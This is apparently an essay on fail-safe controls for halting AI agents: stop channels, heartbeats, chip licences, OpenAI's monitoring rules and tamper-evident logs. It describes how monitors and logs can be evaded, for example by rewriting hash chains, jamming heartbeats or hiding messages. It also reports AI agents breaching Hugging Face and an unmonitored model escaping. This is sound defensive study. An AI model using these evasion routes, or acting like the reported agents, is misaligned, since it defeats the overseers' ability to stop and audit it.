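Britain planned to replace 47 million meters with ones that energy companies could turn off remotely, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a blog post announcing Anderson and Fuloria's paper. The companies wanted to move customers who didn't pay their bills to prepayment without going to court. Anderson and Fuloria objected that the same switch would let an attacker cut off a whole country's homes without attacking a power station.

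In their scenario, the attacker takes over the central system that controls the meters and orders them all to cut off the supply. He then orders them to replace their cryptographic keys with new ones that only he knows, or that nobody knows, so the company cannot switch the meters back on. Electricians and householders bypass the meters with jump leads. Some people die from cold, medical equipment failure, or electrocution, and replacing the meters takes years. Anderson and Fuloria suggest that the attacker might be a hostile state, a terrorist group, environmental activists, or a criminal who turns off a few meters and demands a ransom to spare the rest.

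A properly designed stop-only fallback would accept the forged order to disconnect but reject the order to change keys, so the company could restore the supply once its checker worked again. That would avoid the years of replacing meters, but it would not prevent the deaths during a few winter days without heating.

Anderson and Fuloria also reject giving every customer an emergency "on" switch. They warn that if the controls were insecure, criminals might switch prepayment meters back to credit, letting customers use electricity without paying first. An emergency switch would let customers undo a shutoff without any check, and allowing this without limit causes trouble even here, where being off is the main danger.

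### What happened to Viasat's modems

Attackers did something similar to a satellite internet network on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that an intruder exploited a misconfigured remote-access device to reach the trusted part of the network from which staff managed customers' modems. The intruder then sent what Viasat calls "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once, overwriting data they needed to connect.

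The attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems on the network. Viasat's head of information security gave these numbers at a conference in 2023, as reported in CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. He said the attackers also sent Viasat's servers more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so that disconnected modems could not rejoin the network. US and Ukrainian officials blame Russia.

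The attack also harmed people who had nothing to do with the war. Nine months later, Valentino reported in *Aerospace America* that, according to a Johns Hopkins University study, the operator Enercon had lost control of a fifth of its wind turbines in Germany. Experts still disagreed about how the attack had worked. A security researcher who took apart one of the modems concluded that the attackers had installed software to wipe its memory, but Viasat had said it found no evidence of tampering with the modem software. On either account, the attackers needed only access to the management network.

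The Viasat case is good evidence that commands sent through a compromised management network can disable tens of thousands of machines within hours, although the machines were modems rather than AI agents and Viasat had no fallback that accepted unchecked stops. A signature check at each modem would not have prevented this if the intruder had also controlled the computer that signed the commands. The case also shows that calling a forged stop a temporary loss of service can be misleading. A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat could not bring all of them back over the air, and by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. A fallback for AI agents should therefore pause them without erasing the memory, keys or settings they need to resume.

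Gregory Falco, who co-wrote the Johns Hopkins study, told Valentino that the intruder's access would not have mattered if Viasat had verified every command, including those from inside its network. Another security expert warned in the same article that each added control makes a network less accessible and that staff might struggle to keep customers connected.

### Limiting what a forger can stop

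Anderson and Fuloria propose several remedies for smart meters, and some transfer better than others to AI agents. One is delay: if a meter had to warn the customer and wait, say, fourteen days before moving to prepayment, a mass attack by that route would become obvious before anyone lost power. Delay is more useful for releases, which can usually wait, than for a stop command to a dangerous agent, which can't.

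Another remedy is shared control. Each meter could carry the keys of all six major British suppliers, so that if one supplier lost its key, its customers could move to another. But an attacker who stole any of the six keys could take over everyone's meters. Anderson and Fuloria suggest requiring two suppliers, or a supplier and the regulator, to act together, and limiting the number of takeovers to a few thousand a day. The limit would also slow recovery. At 4,000 a day, moving the four million customers of one compromised supplier would take 1,000 days, so someone would need the power to lift the limit in an emergency, and attackers would target that person.

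A limit on unchecked stops has a similar weakness. Suppose the data centre's fallback lets unchecked commands halt at most 500 agents an hour. The operator's order to stop the 300 agents that are deleting records takes effect at once, while a forger would need 20 hours to halt all 10,000. But a forger could use up the hour's allowance on harmless agents just before the operator's order arrives. When the limit is reached, the channel should therefore require confirmation from three administrators, by telephone if necessary, instead of refusing further stops. That also covers the case in which all 10,000 agents need to stop.

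Backup keys help with a different failure, in which operators have lost their private key or suspect that a thief has copied it. Anderson and Fuloria describe how Microsoft builds a second verification key into Windows and keeps the matching signing key offline in a vault. With the same arrangement, the operators could still send a signed stop. A backup key doesn't help if the software that checks signatures has crashed, and Anderson and Fuloria doubt that it would be enough against an attacker who had taken a job at the company.

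Their remaining remedies make a stop less harmful to the people it affects. One is a reserve, such as the 20 or so kilowatt-hours that a customer without credit can unlock on many prepayment meters by pressing a button. Another is for the supplier to respond to a power shortage by raising the price tenfold for two hours instead of cutting anyone off, so that households with batteries switch to them and the rest can still buy power. Similarly, a stop command from an unverified sender could leave an AI system able to read files but not change them, or let a customer service agent finish its open conversations but start no new ones. The operators would lose some protection against a misbehaving agent, but a forger would gain much less.

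### Kill switches in chips

The same dispute has arisen over switches built into the chips that run AI systems. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss chips that would slow down or stop unless a regulator kept renewing their digital licence. They call the idea highly speculative. They also warn that malicious actors, or AI systems pursuing their own goals, could use a remote disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and in some cases endangering people. Sastry and colleagues would limit such mechanisms, if regulators use them at all, to narrow cases in which the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

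Sastry and colleagues also consider requiring several parties to approve a large training run, and compare this to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. This would prevent anyone from acting alone, but it would give each party a veto. If seven parties all had to sign and each was reachable with probability 0.8, as in the table above, approval would be available only 21% of the time. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists how to handle a signatory who doesn't respond as an open problem. He judges that off-switches in chips still need research and development, and thinks remote disabling also faces a political obstacle, because many states would not let another government turn off their computers.

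In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide on demand. They ask what features an effective switch would need. Security against forged halts should be high on the list, because the more computers a single order can stop, the more an attacker gains by forging it. Barnett and Scher would still accept a good deal of risk of forged halts, because they believe AI development without such a switch is likely to end in catastrophe.

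The chipmaker Nvidia opposes kill switches altogether. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. He compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Reber was writing shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025).

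The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports a US bill that, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, would require exporters to build security mechanisms such as location checks into advanced chips. In a reply in *The Chip Security Act*, the organisation quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. It also argues that a location check is not a kill switch, because the check only times a signal to establish roughly where a chip is. This answers the charge against the bill but not Nvidia's argument against kill switches.

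Nvidia's argument is strong against a permanent switch that someone other than the owner controls. It is weaker against a company's stop channel for its own agents, because Nvidia accepts optional software features that the user controls, such as remotely wiping a phone. The objection about a single point of failure still applies to any stop that depends on one key or one person. Guillotine's three-vote requirement partly addresses this problem, while a fallback that obeys every sender makes it worse.

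### Where stopping is itself dangerous

Nvidia's chips also run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Cutting the power to a chip in a moving car does not make the car safe. For systems like these, engineers have to decide beforehand what a stop command should do. A car might pull over, and an AI system that balances an electricity network might hand over to a simpler controller. Obeying an unverified stop command is then tolerable, because a forger can only put the system into a state that engineers have already judged safe. If no such state exists, the system should reject unverified remote stop commands, and only someone on site who can see what it is doing should be able to stop it without a signature.

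Ordinary office work can need the same care. An agent that stops halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without paying it into the other. The fallback could instead let each agent finish its current action but not start another. At one action a minute, the 300 agents in the data centre would then delete at most 300 more records after the order arrived.

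## Should the AI halt when the channel goes silent?

A fallback that obeys unsigned stop commands does not help if the command never arrives. If a cable is cut, a router crashes or an attacker blocks the link, the AI system keeps running, just as it would if its checker rejected every command. Engineers can instead make the system's permission to run expire unless regular messages renew it. The system then halts without an order when the messages stop arriving.

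Engineers call such a device a dead-man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep pressed for the train to move. For an AI system, it can work as follows:

1. The overseers' console sends a signed, numbered heartbeat at regular intervals.
2. A gate between the AI system and its tools checks the signature and number of each heartbeat. If both are right, it restarts a timer.
3. If the timer reaches its limit, the gate cuts off the AI system's tools, credentials or power.
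4. The AI system stays halted until the overseers release it.

Anyone who wants to keep the AI system running unsupervised now has to forge heartbeats, which the signature makes hard, because blocking them only stops it. (A satellite's command timer also reacts to silence, but it opens the link instead of stopping the machine.)

If the signature checker breaks, no heartbeats get through, the timer runs out and the AI system halts. This approach, close and halt, works even if nobody has noticed that the checker is broken. It doesn't work against a thief who has copied the console's private key and can send valid heartbeats indefinitely. It also fails if the timer freezes, unless the gate shuts by default and needs a fresh signal from the timer every few seconds to stay open. A heartbeat shows only that the console is running, so if a program sends it automatically, it continues even when the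 operator has fallen asleep or the monitoring software has crashed.

### How long a silence?

Networks lose messages, so the gate has to tolerate some silence. Suppose that a heartbeat is due every 10 seconds, which makes 3,153,600 a year, and that the network loses each one with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. (Both figures are invented for illustration.) If the gate halts the AI system after k misses in a row, the expected number of false halts a year is roughly

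3,153,600 × 0.001^k.

| Misses in a row before a halt | False halts a year from random losses | Effect of one five-minute outage | Longest run after the last heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 3,150 | Halt | 10 seconds |
| 2 | About 3 | Halt | 20 seconds |
| 3 | About 0.003 | Halt | 30 seconds |
| 31 | Practically none | No halt | 5 minutes 10 seconds |

If heartbeat losses are independent, waiting for three misses before halting gives only one false halt in about 300 years. Even if each of the data centre's 10,000 agents had its own heartbeat, there would be only about 32 false halts a year among them. But network faults tend to come in bursts. If losing one heartbeat raises the chance of losing the next to 50%, while the overall loss rate stays at 0.1%, the three-miss rule falsely halts a single AI system about 390 times a year.

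A single five-minute outage invalidates the calculation. It removes 30 heartbeats in a row, which would have a probability of 1 in 10^90 if losses were independent. The outage halts the AI system under any of the first three rules, and if all 10,000 agents depend on the same link, they all halt together.

Operators can avoid halting the AI system during such an outage by setting the threshold at 31 misses. But the system would then also run for over five minutes when an attack causes the silence, and the 300 agents that were deleting customer records would complete about 1,550 more actions.

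This trade-off holds for any permission that expires. Let V be how long a permission lasts and R the time between renewals. An outage shorter than V − R halts no AI system, because each has at least that much permission left when the outage begins. For the same reason, if the overseers deliberately stop renewing permission, the AI system keeps running for at least V − R. More frequent renewals narrow the gap between V − R and V, but they cannot make the AI system both tolerate long outages and halt quickly when the link is cut.

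A long V is less dangerous if operators can also send an ordinary stop command, which takes effect at once as long as the channel works. The timer then matters only when the channel is blocked or broken.

### Heartbeats in Guillotine

In Guillotine, the hypervisor design from Mickens and colleagues, the control console and the processor cores that run the hypervisor send each other heartbeats. If either side fails to receive one, the system skips the milder levels, probation and severed, and goes straight to offline, which cuts power to both the model and the hypervisor.

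On the network in the example above, halting after one miss would cause more than eight false halts a day, and reversing each one would require five administrators. But Guillotine's heartbeats travel over dedicated wiring, which should lose far fewer messages than a network. The AI model's cores aren't connected to this wiring, so the model can't jam it or forge a heartbeat. Mickens and colleagues don't specify a heartbeat interval.

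Going offline is the right response if the hypervisor has failed one of its own checks, because the severed level depends on the hypervisor to keep the model's connections shut. It is less clearly right if only the console has gone silent. Severing the model would stop it from acting and preserve its working memory for investigators, whereas cutting the power normally erases that memory. The argument for going offline anyway is that the hypervisor cannot tell whether the console has crashed or an intruder has disconnected it.

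The design also doesn't specify what happens if the console fails. Normally, the console takes the system offline by operating switches that disconnect the cables, which it cannot do if it has failed. The switches would need their own timers, so that they open unless a working console keeps them closed.

### Licences that run out

A chip in a building without an internet connection cannot receive a heartbeat every 10 seconds. Offline licensing applies the same principle with permissions that last for days or weeks. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers might be able to add to existing AI chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.

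A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that specifies one chip, a licence number and how many clock cycles the chip may run. The chip accepts a licence only if the signature is valid under the regulator's public key and the number is higher than any it has used before. It then counts down its allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence and blocks all computation if it finds none. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second.

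Regulators stop a chip by not issuing its next licence, so there is no stop command for the owner to block. But each licence covers an amount of work rather than a period of time, so an owner can keep a chip licensed for months by leaving it switched on but idle.

If the part of the chip that checks licences breaks, the chip halts once its allowance runs out, even if its owner has done nothing wrong. Petrie also suggests comparing several usage meters to detect tampering and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree. A faulty meter could then halt the chip immediately. If a regulator's key leaks, however, owners can write their own licences and keep their chips running with no sign of trouble. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence, as Petrie proposes, would make a leak less damaging but add more points at which a genuine licence could be delayed.

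Protecting against replayed licences also delays a shutdown. To remember which licences it has used, the chip needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of it. Suppose each licence uses one bit and a chip has 100 bits to last five years. Each licence must then last 18 days on average, so a chip in constant use could run for 18 days after regulators decided to stop it.

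Owners could extend that time by stockpiling licences. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones. But he also wants chips to store several licences if possible, so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt legitimate work. Each stored licence lets a chip run longer during an outage, but also longer against the regulator's wishes.

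### Thousands of switches in one chip

An attacker can unlock a chip secured by firmware by bypassing a single check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block performs a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, until its own allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

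To renew its allowance, a block generates a random number it has never used before, and the chip's owner passes this number to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. This prevents replay of old licences without any record of them, so licences can be short. Petrie's examples assume about one licence a day.

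Redundancy makes the lock hard to break but gives the chip more ways to fail. Suppose that one dead block spoils the chip's results. If each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips will stop for that reason. If the chance is one in 100,000, nearly 10% will. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use and expects ordinary chip-design techniques to control the problem. Designers could let a chip route around dead blocks, but an attacker might use the same mechanism to bypass working ones.

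The most serious failure is the loss of the authoriser's private key. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no block would receive another valid licence, and the chips would be permanently disabled. The blocks could not accept a replacement key, because the public key is fixed in the circuit to prevent tampering. The satellite fails in the opposite way, by continuing to run while rejecting every command. To protect the private key, Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several places, hardware security modules and strict physical access controls.

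If a thief copies the key instead, the off-switch stops working for every chip that uses it, and again nothing visibly fails. Petrie recommends that several parties hold the key jointly and that different batches of chips use different keys.

For network failures, he proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. But a long licence doesn't help after a power cut, because every allowance restarts at zero. In the main design, the blocks then need licences for new random numbers, so the owner can't fetch the licences in advance. A storm that cut both power and communications would leave the chips idle until somebody restored contact with the authoriser, even after the power came back.

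Licences that last for days also expire far too slowly for an incident like the one in the data centre, because the 300 agents would carry out 432,000 actions in a single day. Expiring licences are better suited to stolen or smuggled chips, because, as Petrie points out, nobody has a reliable way to send those chips an off signal.

### The shutdown that exposed Triton

In the Triton attack on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical refinery, a close-and-halt response exposed the intruder. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) dates the attack to August 2017. The security firm FireEye found that the attacker had remotely accessed an engineering workstation and used it to reprogram some of the controllers.

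These controllers run the same logic on three processors and compare the results. They began a safe shutdown when "application code between redundant processing units failed a validation check", according to FireEye's report, quoted in CircleID's *TRITON Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017). The controllers could not recognise an attack, and reacted to the mismatch as they would to a broken processor. The shutdown prompted the plant's owner to start the investigation that uncovered the malware.

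If the controllers had carried on despite the mismatch, the plant would have lost no production, but the attacker could have corrected the mistake and tried again. FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker shut the plant down by accident while working towards physical damage (Automation World, *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*).

The discovery therefore depended on the attacker's error. Comparing the processors would probably not have caught malicious code that all three had loaded correctly. Another protection had already lapsed without causing a halt. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the controller's physical key switch was in its "program" position. Attacks that cause no mismatch may also never become known, which creates a selection effect.

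A halt exposes an attack only if somebody investigates the cause. The refinery's owner did, presumably because the shutdown was unusual and expensive. Operators who saw eight false halts a day would soon restart the system without investigating. A rule that halts after one missed heartbeat could therefore be worse at revealing intruders than one that waits for three, even though it reacts faster.

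### What an outage or a jammer costs

The close-and-halt policy is easy to exploit for an attacker who only wants to stop the work, because he needs no key or console access. Under the three-miss rule, he has to jam the link for 30 seconds. If people then take an hour to check and restart the agents, he can keep the whole data centre idle with 24 bursts a day, or 12 minutes of jamming in total.

Operators can reduce this advantage by letting the AI system resume automatically when valid heartbeats return after a short silence. The release is still checked, because the gate verifies the new heartbeat's signature. But automatic resumption would have hidden a shutdown like the one that exposed Triton. A reasonable compromise is to resume automatically after the first short silence, record it, and require a person to investigate if silences recur or last longer than a few minutes.

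Tamper detection can also give attackers a way to shut a system down. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) favour hardware that erases its keys or disables itself when it detects an intrusion, because an attacker gains nothing by seizing it. They concede that this "risks becoming a denial-of-service vector". Petrie's security blocks could include a detector that resets their allowance when someone interferes with the voltage, so a poor power supply might also halt them.

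An outage at a licence issuer would do more harm than a jammed link, because it would affect every customer at once. If licences last seven days and chips renew them daily, chips in constant use would keep running for the first six days of an outage, then all stop during the seventh. The issuer would have plenty of warning, but some faults, such as the destruction of its keys, would take longer than a week to repair or could not be repaired.

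The damage grows with the reach of the scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists offline licensing among the tools for a worldwide "pause button" on the training of very powerful AI. A worldwide system with one issuer would halt hospitals' chips along with those of AI companies, unless the rules exempted hospitals. Others would then have a reason to forge the exemption.

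### Slowing the AI instead of stopping it

Silence is weak evidence of an attack, which is a reason to respond in stages. One response milder than halting is to slow the AI system down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes circuits that restrict a chip's access to its own memory while it runs. In simulations of an Nvidia A100 chip, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced the speed of language-model calculations by up to 80%. Most of the other programs tested slowed much less, so a shared chip could continue with other work.

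The right restriction depends on what the model is doing. Shrinking a shared memory store called the L2 cache greatly slows a model that is reading its instructions but hardly affects one that is writing its answer. Adding a delay to the same cache has roughly the opposite effect. A controller that applied only one of these restrictions would leave part of the model's work at nearly full speed.

Ma and colleagues argue that a throttled AI must either take longer over the same work, which gives people time to investigate, or switch to a weaker model. With an 80% cut, the 300 agents would need two and a half hours for the 9,000 actions they would otherwise complete in 30 minutes. This delay is useful if someone is about to intervene, but much less so if a single action does the harm, such as deleting a whole database, because the agent needs to write only one command and the database server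 then runs it at full speed.

Throttling by command also brings back the original problem. Ma and colleagues require cryptographic validation of any trigger from outside the chip, and they expect the AI or a human attacker to try to intercept or block it. If the validator fails, the command to slow down has no effect. A throttle that engages whenever heartbeats stop needs no command, so it avoids this problem.

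The other milder response is read-only operation. It prevents all the deletions, but an agent can still collect confidential data and may be able to send it out, since a request to read a web page can carry information in the address. Blocking outside connections as well would prevent this, but it would also stop much of the agents' ordinary work. The gate also has to distinguish reading from writing without using the broken checker.

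The data centre could combine these responses by making agents read-only after 30 seconds of silence and halting them after 310 seconds. A short burst of lost heartbeats would restrict work for a few seconds instead of forcing a restart. In a real attack, agents could keep reading for up to 280 seconds longer than if they were halted at 30 seconds, but they couldn't change anything. This is probably a good trade-off for agents that handle routine accounts. For an AI system that could find security flaws or copy its own software elsewhere, reading may be the dangerous part, so the gate should halt it after 30 seconds.

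In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which of the remaining work could safely resume.

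### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The same statement, from 18 August 2026, sets out OpenAI's 30-minute rule, under which permission to continue expires after an alarm instead of after a silence. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

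Under the rule, a team that is still unsure after half an hour has to pause the activity, so an attacker gains little by merely confusing the investigation. But the rule relies on people to meet the deadline. OpenAI does not describe a timer that pauses the activity if nobody answers the page, whereas a dead-man's switch would halt it in that case.

Issuing an alert also adds to the 30-minute delay. OpenAI aims to issue one within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity, a target that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the activity would continue for an hour, and the 300 agents would carry out 18,000 actions in that time.

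OpenAI uses a faster and more automatic version for customers. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor that can pause or stop tasks run by Astra, a model OpenAI considers capable of critical cyberattacks. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. In software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops, because often nobody is watching. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

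Automatic stopping still doesn't guarantee that the AI system halts before it does harm. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* says that the monitor reviews actions asynchronously, so the agent need not wait for the result. The monitor can also miss problems, and the guide advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

Both versions begin with a flag, so they offer no protection when the monitor isn't running. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that nothing had been monitoring the model that escaped. A 30-minute rule would not have stopped that model, because the 30 minutes would never have started. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. To guard against the monitor crashing mid-run, the run would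 also have to stop whenever it went too long without a signal that the monitor was working.

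## What should happen to logs and monitors when their protection fails?

A crashed monitor or a broken log writer does not stop an AI system from working, so people may not notice the failure until they need the records. A forged command does harm as soon as the channel accepts it, but a forged log entry has no effect until somebody reads it, perhaps weeks later. It can then mislead investigators, whereas a missing entry only leaves them with nothing to find. If the 300 agents that deleted customer records could add an entry saying that a manager had approved the deletions, investigators might blame the manager.

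Accepting unverified messages when protection fails is much easier to defend for logs than for command channels. Rejecting unsigned log entries keeps out forgeries, but it also discards every true record of what the agents did while the signer was broken. Unsigned entries still have some value as long as readers can tell that they are unsigned. The exception is a log that other software acts on. The shutdown controller in *Safe AI Evaluation*, for example, reads task records to decide what to cancel, so a forged record could have the same effect as a false command.

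### A log with four entries

Most tamper-evident logs rely on a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody can, in practice, find another text with the same one. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising and recording what AI agents do, also gives each entry a sequence number, and computes the entry's own hash from the previous hash, the number and the content. With invented hashes shortened to four characters, such a log might look like this:

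| No. | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:11, agent 12 opens the customer database | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 03:12, agent 12 deletes 40 customer records | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 03:13, agent 12 writes a summary of its work | a94b | 03f2 |
| 4 | 03:14, agent 12 closes the database | 03f2 | d85a |

Suppose that an intruder wants to hide the deletion, and that a verifier later recomputes every hash from the beginning:

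- If he changes "deletes" to "reads" in entry 2, the content no longer produces the hash a94b.
- If he removes entry 2, the numbers jump from 1 to 3, and entry 3 refers to a hash that no remaining entry has.
- If he also renumbers the later entries to close the gap, their hashes no longer match, because each hash depends on the number.
- If he renumbers the later entries and recomputes all their hashes, the log passes every test.

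Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can therefore hide the deletion, unless somebody else has kept a copy of the newest hash and the number of entries. A note elsewhere reading "4 entries, d85a" would expose the shortened log, and would also expose the simpler trick of cutting off the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so entries 1 to 3 look like a complete log. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation stops an intruder who can edit the file but doesn't have the key, though not an administrator who has the key and can edit the file.

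Operators then have to decide how often to store the newest hash elsewhere. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, suggests storing it after every privileged action when the risk is high, and only at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. In the data centre, 10,000 agents taking one action a minute write 600,000 entries an hour. If the hash is copied once an hour, an intruder could rewrite up to 600,000 recent entries without causing a mismatch with the stored copy.

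A chain also can't reveal an action that never reached the log writer. If agent 12 deletes the records by a route that bypasses the log, the next recorded event becomes entry 2, and the chain has no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it protects only the events that reach the recorder.

### Recording outside the agents' reach

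*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording agents at five points they must pass through to act: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. The paper assumes that in most current systems "the record is produced by the suspects", so it has separate programs, called witnesses, do the recording instead of the agents. Each witness keeps its signing keys in a protected area of the processor, numbers the entries on each channel and chains their hashes. It also continuously publishes summary hashes to a separate append-only log.

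Because the entries are numbered, a missing one can trigger an alarm while the system is still running. If a compromised part of the logging system drops entry 2, the gap becomes visible when entry 3 arrives, and the alarm can then hold an agent's action until a person countersigns it. But if the witness crashes after entry 1, no later entry arrives to expose the loss. A witness would therefore have to write an entry at regular intervals even when nothing happens, so that its log also serves as a heartbeat.

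Before the agents start work, the operator signs a list of which known channels the witnesses cover and which they don't. Investigators can then tell whether a missing record disappeared or never existed.

HANSARD can't detect actions that an agent takes through a channel without a witness, or messages that it hides in ordinary-looking text. Someone who controls the recording within one organisation can still falsify it, and the design can expose this only by comparing the log with those of other organisations. One alarm looks for harmful work spread across interchangeable agents so that none of them appears responsible, but this works against availability because a company that runs duplicate agents for reliability produces the same pattern. Sardianos and colleagues describe an architecture rather than a working system, and leave open whether the overhead of recording at all five points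 would be acceptable at production speed.

### When the log writer fails

Control AU-5 in NIST's catalogue of security controls covers failures of audit logging. According to CSF Tools' *AU-5*, an organisation must alert named people within a set time and then take further action it has chosen in advance. The guidance mentions three actions: overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down, and generating no more records. The copy on myctrl.tools adds that the choice may depend on the type, location and severity of the failure. A stricter version, which Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* reproduces, requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or reduced service, unless the organisation has another way to keep the log.

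Organisations may also define their own responses, which leaves room for a fourth: keep recording without protection and label the gap.

| Response | Keeps | Gives up | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | A record of everything the system does | The work | Fill the disk to force a halt |
| Overwrite the oldest records | The work and the recent past | The earlier history | Write harmless entries until the incriminating ones are gone |
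| Stop recording | The work and the existing records | Any record of what happens next | Break the log writer, then act unobserved |
| Record unprotected and label the gap | The work and a usable account of it | Proof that the account is genuine | Break the signer, then add false entries or remove true ones |

Windows has a setting that stops the machine with an error message if for any reason it can't write to its security log. According to Microsoft's *Audit: Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits*, the usual cause is a full log that the machine isn't allowed to overwrite. An administrator then has to sign in, clear the log and reset the option.

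Microsoft warns that an attacker could force a shutdown by generating enough sign-ins and other security events. The abrupt halt may also irreparably damage data that a program is using. Microsoft leaves the shutdown setting off by default on standalone servers and client computers, and Tenable's *Ensure 'Audit: Shut down system immediately …' is set to 'Disabled'* recommends keeping it off. After an administrator recovers a halted machine, Windows labels the possible gap in the log with an event warning that some activity may be missing, according to Tenable's *Ensure 'Audit Security State Change' is set to include 'Success'*.

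A single agent can fill a log quickly. Suppose the data centre's log has room for 50 million entries. Its 10,000 agents, each taking one action a minute, would fill it in about three and a half days, but one agent stuck in a loop that writes 10,000 entries a second would fill it in 83 minutes. If the system is set to stop when the log is full, that agent halts the whole data centre. If it is set to overwrite the oldest records, the loop erases everything logged before it began. Giving each agent a fixed allowance of log entries, and halting only an agent that exceeds it, would make both attacks less effective.

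The catalogue itself, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, describes further protections against erasure, such as keeping logs on a physically separate system or on write-once media, and requiring two people to authorise a deletion. It also warns that privileged users who are being audited may suppress or alter the records. An AI agent with administrator rights could do the same to records of its own actions.

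If the log writer discards entries it can't sign, an attacker can stop the log faster by deleting its signing key than by filling its disk. The overseers then get no new entries while the agents keep working. If the writer instead keeps recording without signatures, only the new entries are in doubt, because the public key still verifies the old ones. An attacker who copies the key is more dangerous, because he can forge new entries and rewrite old ones. But if he changes anything recorded before the log's newest hash was last copied elsewhere, the log will no longer match that copy.

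Stopping logging most affects the people who later have to explain an incident. In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Lim (2026) ran a simulation with entirely synthetic data in which a company could diagnose 0% of failures with no logs of an AI system's inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs and 79% with complete logs.

A log writer that has lost its key could label the gap as follows:

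1. It writes an entry giving the time, the reason for the failure, and the number and hash of the last signed entry.
2. It keeps numbering and chaining new entries, without signatures, and sends copies to a second machine.
3. When the signer works again, it signs a closing entry that contains the hash of the last unsigned one.

The closing entry makes later changes to the unsigned entries detectable, but not changes made before it was written. An intruder can't disguise the unsigned entries as signed ones, because that would require the missing key. If the log writer has crashed, another component has to record the gap.

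The fallback should not make the log's contents public. *AuthGuard-R* notes that a hash chain does not keep a log confidential, and that such logs can contain locations and other sensitive details. If the failed key store also holds the encryption keys, the log writer could temporarily record who did what and when, without the text of messages.

### What an unsigned record can prove

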